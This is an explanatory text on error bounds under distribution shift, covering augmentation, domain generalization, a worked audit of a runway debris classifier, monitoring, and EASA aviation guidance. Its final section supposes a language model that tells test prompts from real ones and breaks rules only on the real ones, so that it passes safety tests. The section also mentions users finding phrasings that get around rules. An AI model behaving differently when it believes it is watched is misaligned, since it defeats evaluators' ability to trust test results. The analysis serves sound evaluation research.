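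Aminian and colleagues used their bound to choose γ for logistic regression with 1,000 examples. With Gaussian outliers equal to 35% of the training data, the loss on clean data was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.20 with the γ from the bound, and 0.16 with the best γ from a grid search. The γ from the bound gave a lower loss than ordinary training at all five outlier ratios they tested. With Pareto outliers, whose heavy tails are the main reason for the theory, the largest improvement was only 0.02, because ordinary training already had a loss of 0.03 or less.

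The bound was less accurate about how γ should change. In theory, a larger shift calls for a more negative γ if the other constants stay the same. In the Gaussian test, the best γ fell from −0.53 to −3.86 as the ratio rose from 0.1% to 35%, then rose to −1.23 at 70%. Choosing γ also requires values for the total variation distance and the size of the losses on clean data, which a company would have to estimate or assume.

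Negative tilting is unsuitable when rare, difficult examples become more common. If the filter often fails on Spanish mail and the Spanish share is about to grow, ignoring large losses makes the problem worse. The worst-case formula for a KL radius uses the same exponential average with a positive coefficient, which gives large losses more influence.

### Data augmentation as a deliberate shift

Data augmentation adds modified copies of the training examples, such as slightly rotated images, and so creates a shift on purpose. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, treat the augmented data as P and the original data, on which they evaluate the model, as Q. Their bound is the sum of three terms:

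- √(2σ²·D(Q‖P)), for the difference between the original and augmented data.
- √(2σ²·I(W;S)/n), for the model's dependence on the n original examples.
- The average over the examples of √(2σ²·I(W;E | Zᵢ = z)/k), for its dependence on E, the k random modifications applied to each example.

Stronger augmentation increases the first term but can reduce the second, because the model learns less about each original example. Making more modified copies of each example reduces the third term. If a company applies every possible modification to every example, the third term disappears, because the modifications are no longer chosen at random.

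Bouyahia and colleagues calculate the bound's terms for the average of normal data with added Gaussian noise, using single-example information and a squared distance with an upper limit. If that limit is 1, the data have variance 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of 100 examples has ten noisy copies, the shift term is 0.076 and the augmentation term is 0.136. The dependence term is 0.050 without augmentation, so adding noise can reduce it by at most 0.050, while the other two terms add 0.212 to the bound. Their plots also show the total bound rising with the amount of noise.

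The bound therefore correctly indicates that augmentation should be avoided here, because random noise only makes the estimated mean less accurate, so the example can't explain why augmentation helps image classifiers. Bouyahia and colleagues also ran experiments with small rotations and translations on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They report that the bound reliably tracked the true gap.

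They choose an augmentation's strength by its diameter Δ, the largest average distance it moves any example. If the original density changes by at most L per unit of distance and the augmented density is never below c, then D(Q‖P) ≤ LΔ/c. For one feature between 0 and 1 with L = 0.5, Δ = 0.02 and c = 0.75, the bound is 0.013 nats, which limits the shift gap to 0.082 for a loss between 0 and 1.

The same assumptions give a tighter limit. The two densities differ by at most LΔ, and the KL divergence is at most the chi-squared divergence. For data in a region of volume 1, D(Q‖P) is therefore at most (LΔ)²/c. In the example, this reduces the limit on the shift gap from 0.082 to 0.008. A company that used the first formula would choose much weaker augmentation than it needs to.

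When augmentation matches the deployment data, for example when the new images are rotated in the same way as the augmented ones, P and Q coincide and the shift term is zero. The rotations must also preserve the labels, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

### Comparing bounds with measured error

Testing whether a bound holds requires comparing its numerical value with the error on labelled target data. Enabe and Provasi's fixed-size bound did not hold on some real shifts. The certificates of Weber and colleagues held under random shifts, but a bound can also hold because it is loose.

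A vacuous bound may still rank models or shifts correctly. Testing this requires comparing many models or shifts using only information available before deployment. Poudel's penalty failed this test on stock indices when he calculated it from the training data alone.

A more recent study measures how the gap changes as the quantities in a bound change. It concerns domain generalization, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) defines as training on labelled data from several domains to perform well in an unseen one. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, derive a bound that includes a term for the random choice of source domains. Their concentration inequality gives this term as

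2·√(ln(2/δ)/(m·V²·K))

where m is the number of source domains, V measures how similar the domains' feature distributions are, and K is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space. More domains, more similar features or greater curvature should all reduce the gap.

They tested two of these predictions on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, three image benchmarks whose domains include photographs and clip art. In each run, they left one domain out of training and measured the gap as the test error on that domain minus the average training error on the others. They varied the curvature by placing the features on spheres of different sizes, since a smaller sphere is more curved. They varied the number of domains by training on one, two or three, and then on six artificial domains made by mixing pairs of the originals.

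In most cases, the gap shrank as the curvature or the number of domains increased. For photographs in PACS, however, the gap stayed low at every curvature and fluctuated at random as the number of domains changed. For clip art in Office-Home, the number of domains had little effect.

These results support the predicted directions, but Wang and colleagues don't compare the measured gaps with the bound's values. With three source domains and δ = 0.05, the domain term alone is 2.2/(V√K), so it falls below 0.1 only if V√K exceeds 22. The trends also have simpler explanations. Training on more domains gives the model more varied examples, and a smaller sphere restricts the features it can learn.

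A smaller gap between training and target error doesn't necessarily mean a lower target error. If a restriction raises the training error from 2% to 10% and leaves the target error at 30%, the gap falls from 28 to 20 points, but the model is no better on the new domain. Testing whether lowering a bound lowers the target error would require training the same model with and without the penalty, on several shifts, and reporting the training error, each term of the bound and the target error for both versions.

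## Judging a guarantee for a model in use

Buyers, auditors and regulators rarely derive a bound themselves. They receive a claim, such as that a model's error rate will stay below 10%, and have to decide whether to rely on it. They can check it by tracing the figure back to the terms of the bound and asking what supports each one.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an airport wants to buy a classifier that detects debris in camera images of its runway. The supplier trained it on 50,000 labelled images from other airports. P is the distribution those images came from, and Q is the distribution of images that the new airport's cameras will record over the next year. The loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 otherwise, and the airport can tolerate an error rate of 10%.

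The supplier first offers a calculation based on training. The training error is 3%, and the mutual information between the model and its sample is at most 1,000 nats. Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the learning gap to √(0.5 × 1,000/50,000) = 0.10, so the error rate under P is at most 13%. That limit is above the airport's tolerance even before accounting for any shift in the data.

The 13% also holds only on average over training runs. The 3% should be an average over runs too, but the supplier has seen only one. At 99% confidence, Xu and Raginsky's single-run version limits the gap to 2.0, which is vacuous. The auditor should also ask where the 1,000 nats came from. A calculation from the noise added during training gives a valid upper limit, but an estimate from a few trained models may be too low.

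The supplier also kept 10,000 labelled images out of training, and the classifier misclassified 4% of them. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, which gives a limit of 5.5%. An exact binomial calculation gives a limit of 4.5%. Both limits apply to the model the airport would buy, however the supplier trained it. For a finished model, a test on source data can therefore replace the dependence term.

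The 1.5-point margin assumes that the images are independent and that the supplier did not use them to choose the classifier. If the supplier took the 10,000 images on only 100 days, and all the images from one day look alike, they count as about 100 independent observations, and the margin rises to 15 points. If the images are independent but the supplier tested 50 versions of the classifier on them and kept the best, the margin is 2.1 points.

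The remaining term is the shift. The supplier assumes that the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.05, which adds five points to each limit. The table also shows larger distances.

| Evidence about the error under P | No shift | TV ≤ 0.05 | TV ≤ 0.10 | TV ≤ 0.20 | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error and mutual information | 13% | 18% | 23% | 33% | the average training run |
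| Source test, Hoeffding | 5.5% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 25.5% | this model, 99% confidence |
| Source test, exact binomial | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 24.5% | this model, 99% confidence |

With the exact calculation and a distance of 0.05, the classifier just meets the airport's tolerance. If the test error stayed at 4%, testing it on a million more images would lower the limit by at most half a percentage point. But if 6% of the new airport's images show snow and none of the supplier's did, the distance is at least 0.06 and the limit is above 10%. The result therefore depends mainly on the shift term, which is the only term nobody has measured in this audit.

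### Questions for a claimed guarantee

The airport can put the same questions to any supplier:

- Which loss does the guarantee limit?
- Which distributions does it cover?
- Does it hold on average over training runs, or with high probability for this model?
- Who supplied the shift term, and from what data?
- What observation would show that the guarantee is false?
- When does it expire?

The choice of loss matters a great deal when one kind of mistake is rare. If 1% of images show debris, a classifier that never reports any has an error rate of only 1%, so a limit of 10% allows it to miss every piece. The airport needs a separate limit on the share of debris that the classifier misses. About 100 of the 10,000 test images would show debris, so the margin on that share is 15 percentage points. The assumed distance of 0.05 doesn't limit the share missed at the new airport, because every debris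 image there could be of a kind the supplier has never seen, and this would add only about 0.01 to the distance.

The description of Q should include a period as well as a place, because a guarantee on the average error over a year does little to limit the error on any particular day. If it snows on 5% of days, the classifier could fail on every snowy day and still have an error rate below 10% over the year.

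Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the radius in the shift term to be either a design requirement or a valid upper confidence limit on the distance, obtained from data. Images alone generally can't provide such a limit on total variation, so the 0.05 has to be a requirement. The supplier then claims that the error rate is at most 10.5% if the distance is at most 0.05, and the airport takes on the risk that the distance is larger.

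The airport can test either the conclusion or the assumption. To test the conclusion, it labels 500 randomly chosen images from its own cameras. If the classifier misclassifies about 70 of them (14%), the airport can reject the 10.5% limit at the 1% significance level.

A classifier trained to tell the airport's images from the supplier's can test the assumption without debris labels. If the distance is 0.05, no classifier can have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, so reaching 54% on 10,000 fresh images from each source would refute the assumption at 99% confidence. The 10.5% bound would then no longer be justified, even if the true error rate were lower.

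### Monitoring and expiry

A guarantee can hold for a limited time when the data change gradually. Suppose the airport's images initially follow P, and their distribution then moves by at most 0.01 in total variation each month. By the triangle inequality, its distance from P after k months is at most 0.01·k. The 5.5% limit from the source test therefore rises by one percentage point a month and passes 10% in the fifth month, so the guarantee holds for four months. The monthly rate of 0.01 is another assumption, and a sudden change would violate it.

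Monitoring adds a condition for withdrawing the guarantee early. Suppose the classifier processes 1,000 images a day and staff check 20 of them, chosen at random. CUSUM, a standard method, keeps a running score that compares two explanations of the results, an error rate of 15% and the permitted 10.5%. Each mistake adds ln(0.15/0.105) = 0.357 to the score, and each correct report subtracts 0.052, but the score never falls below zero. The airport withdraws the guarantee when the score reaches a threshold h.

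A higher threshold h causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. While the error rate stays at or below 10.5%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h checked images. With h = 11.2, this is about 73,000 images, or ten years of checks. If the error rate jumps to 15%, the score reaches the threshold after about 1,100 checked images, or roughly eight weeks. By then the classifier has made about 2,500 more mistakes than the guarantee allows. A jump to 40% triggers the alarm in about five days. A rise to 11% also breaks the guarantee, but this method would rarely detect it because the score tends to drift downwards at that rate.

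These delays hold only if staff can check an image on the day the camera records it. Huang and colleagues point out that in forecasting, the outcome is known only after the forecast period, so the newest labels may describe conditions that have already passed. They conclude that detection has to rely on the inputs available when the forecast is made, and that updates based on late labels should be cautious. Their system leaves the original forecaster unchanged and adds a small correction, which a gate can switch off. This limits the harm from a bad update, but the original forecaster may itself have become less accurate.

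The airport gets 10,000 unlabelled images every ten days, so it can often detect a change in the inputs long before it has enough labels to detect a change in the error rate. But the new and source images have to cover comparable periods. A snowy week looks very different from a full year of source images, even if the full year of new images will match them. A short comparison period therefore causes false alarms, and a long one delays real alarms. Input monitoring also misses any change in the labels alone, such as a new rule about what counts as debris.

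Withdrawing the guarantee helps only if the airport has already decided what to do next, such as having staff inspect the runway until the classifier passes a new labelled test. Poudel suggests using his penalty for a change in the mix of regimes to explain a failure afterwards. Because the penalty is the same for every model, he recommends changing the mix of training data rather than the type of model. That recommendation doesn't follow from his exact formula, in which a model that does equally well in both regimes has no gap.

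### What aviation guidance asks for

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalization gap as the difference between the error computed during development and the expected error in operation.

The concept paper gives an example based on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. With n training examples, the gap is at most

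√((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If d is 10,000, the supplier's 50,000 images give a limit of 0.68 at 99% confidence. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 35 million images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data. Until sharper bounds exist, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the complexity of the model but require a large test set. The source test in the audit is a bound of this kind.

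Neither bound includes a term for distribution shift. The definition refers to the error in operation, but the formula limits the error under the distribution that produced the training data. EASA relies on its data requirements to make the training and operating distributions match, and describes complete and representative data as a prerequisite for deriving a bound. Applicants have to assess completeness and representativeness against the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

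To check completeness, applicants can divide the domain into cells by operating conditions, such as brightness or rainfall, and count the examples in each cell. This works when there are only a few conditions, but ten conditions with five levels each give almost ten million cells, and 50,000 images can fill at most about 0.5% of them. EASA says the assessment needs several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement, partly because it is hard to get reliable information about how often each condition occurs.

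Representative data are independent draws from the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, EASA suggests statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one quantity in two samples. Passing these tests doesn't limit the shift term. With 1,000 images in each sample and a 1% significance level, the test would usually miss a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in a feature's mean. A thousand independent shifts of that size produce a total variation distance of 0.89. EASA warns that tests on simple quantities may be too shallow for images. It also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended distribution and can be checked without labels. Like the two-sample classifier, a discriminator can reveal a shift but can't rule one out.

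The two requirements can conflict, because a data set with equal numbers of images from every cell covers the domain well but has the wrong proportions. The supplier can avoid this by reporting the error rate in each cell. If the classifier's error rates are 2% in dry weather, 6% in rain and 15% in snow, the overall rate is at most 15% for any mix of weather, as long as the images and labels within each kind of weather keep the same distribution.

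Several other objectives correspond to parts of the theory. Applicants have to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is under changes such as replacing some training examples. Uniform stability measures the effect of this kind of change. Applicants also have to use the test data to check the claimed bounds, and they may need a new test set if a disappointing result leads them to revise the model. These checks can expose a faulty calculation or an overly optimistic training error, but they can't reveal a shift if the test data come from the same source as the training data. EASA doesn't yet accept systems that continue to learn in operation, so a guarantee for an approved system would at least concern a fixed model.

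Issue 02 is guidance that applicants can use until formal rules exist, and its foreword states that it isn't definitive. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, makes Issue 02 the basis of the work. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

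EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still describes Issue 03 as a proposal.

The conference paper also lists questions that authorities can ask applicants about the limits of the intended domain, how representative the data are, how the applicant verified generalization, and how the operator will detect data drift and worse performance after deployment. These overlap with the questions the airport should ask. The list doesn't include a question about a numerical limit on the distance between the data and the conditions of use, although a bound on the error in operation needs one.

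### Carrying test results over to language models

Developers test language models on sets of prompts before release, hoping to draw conclusions about real use. Here P is the distribution of test prompts, Q the distribution of user prompts, and the loss is 1 if a response breaks a stated rule. The model is already trained, so the test again replaces the dependence term. Suppose the model breaks the rule in 1% of its responses to test prompts.

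Suppose also that a detector, which could be the language model itself, distinguishes test prompts from real ones with a balanced accuracy of 80%. The total variation distance between their distributions is then at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A bound that adds this distance to the test result can't guarantee a rate below 61%, so it is nearly uninformative.

Some measurements give the AUC instead, the probability that the detector scores a random real prompt higher than a random test prompt. At any threshold, the share of real prompts above it exceeds the share of test prompts above it by at most the total variation distance. The AUC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which gives

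TV ≥ 1 − √(2·(1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.8 shows that the distance is at least 0.37, and an AUC of 0.9 shows that it is at least 0.55.

Given these numbers, the developer has no guarantee, but the model may still behave the same way in use as in testing. The detector may rely on details that don't affect the responses, such as tidier formatting in the test prompts, and the model may break the rule in 1% of responses in both settings. To find out, the developer has to examine the model's behaviour, for example by checking a random sample of real conversations. The developer can also remove a suspected cue from the test prompts and see whether the responses change. If they don't, this rules out only that cue.

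The share of real prompts that a detector can identify while misclassifying at most 1% of the test prompts is more informative here than its balanced accuracy. Suppose the detector is right about 80% of the prompts of each kind, and the model breaks the rule whenever the detector classifies a prompt as real. The model would then break the rule on 20% of the test prompts, and the developer would notice. To break it on only 1% of them, the model would have to be more selective. If the detector can identify 30% of real prompts within that 1% limit, no bound that uses only P, Q and the test result can guarantee a rate of rule-breaking below 30% on real prompts, because a model that broke the rule on exactly those prompts would pass the test.

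Deliberate attempts to make a model fail don't provide the missing guarantee either. Gokavarapu and colleagues criticize inferring that a model is robust because an attack found no counterexample, since the search may have missed one. Users also adapt to the model. If they learn that a certain phrasing gets around a rule, they use it more often, so Q depends on the model and can change after release.

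A bound on the average loss limits rare but severe failures only through their effect on the average. Suppose a minor mistake has a loss of 0.01 and a severe failure has a loss of 1. An average loss of 0.005 could mean minor mistakes in half of all responses, or severe failures in 0.5% of them. Giving severe failures a loss of 1,000 would make the average more sensitive to them, but it would also increase the range of the loss. A total variation distance of 0.05 would then add 50 to the bound.

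The developer can instead count only severe failures. If it finds none in 10,000 independent tests, the rate under P is at most 0.046% at 99% confidence. For a model that answers a million prompts a day, that allows up to 460 severe failures a day. Adding a total variation distance of 0.05 raises the limit to just over 50,000 a day, because a bound of this form is never lower than the distance itself.

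A limit on the density ratio gives a better bound for rare failures, because it multiplies the failure rate instead of adding to it. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the rate of severe failures in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, or 0.46%. To use this limit, the developer has to know that the tests include every kind of prompt users will send, each at least a tenth as often as it occurs in use.
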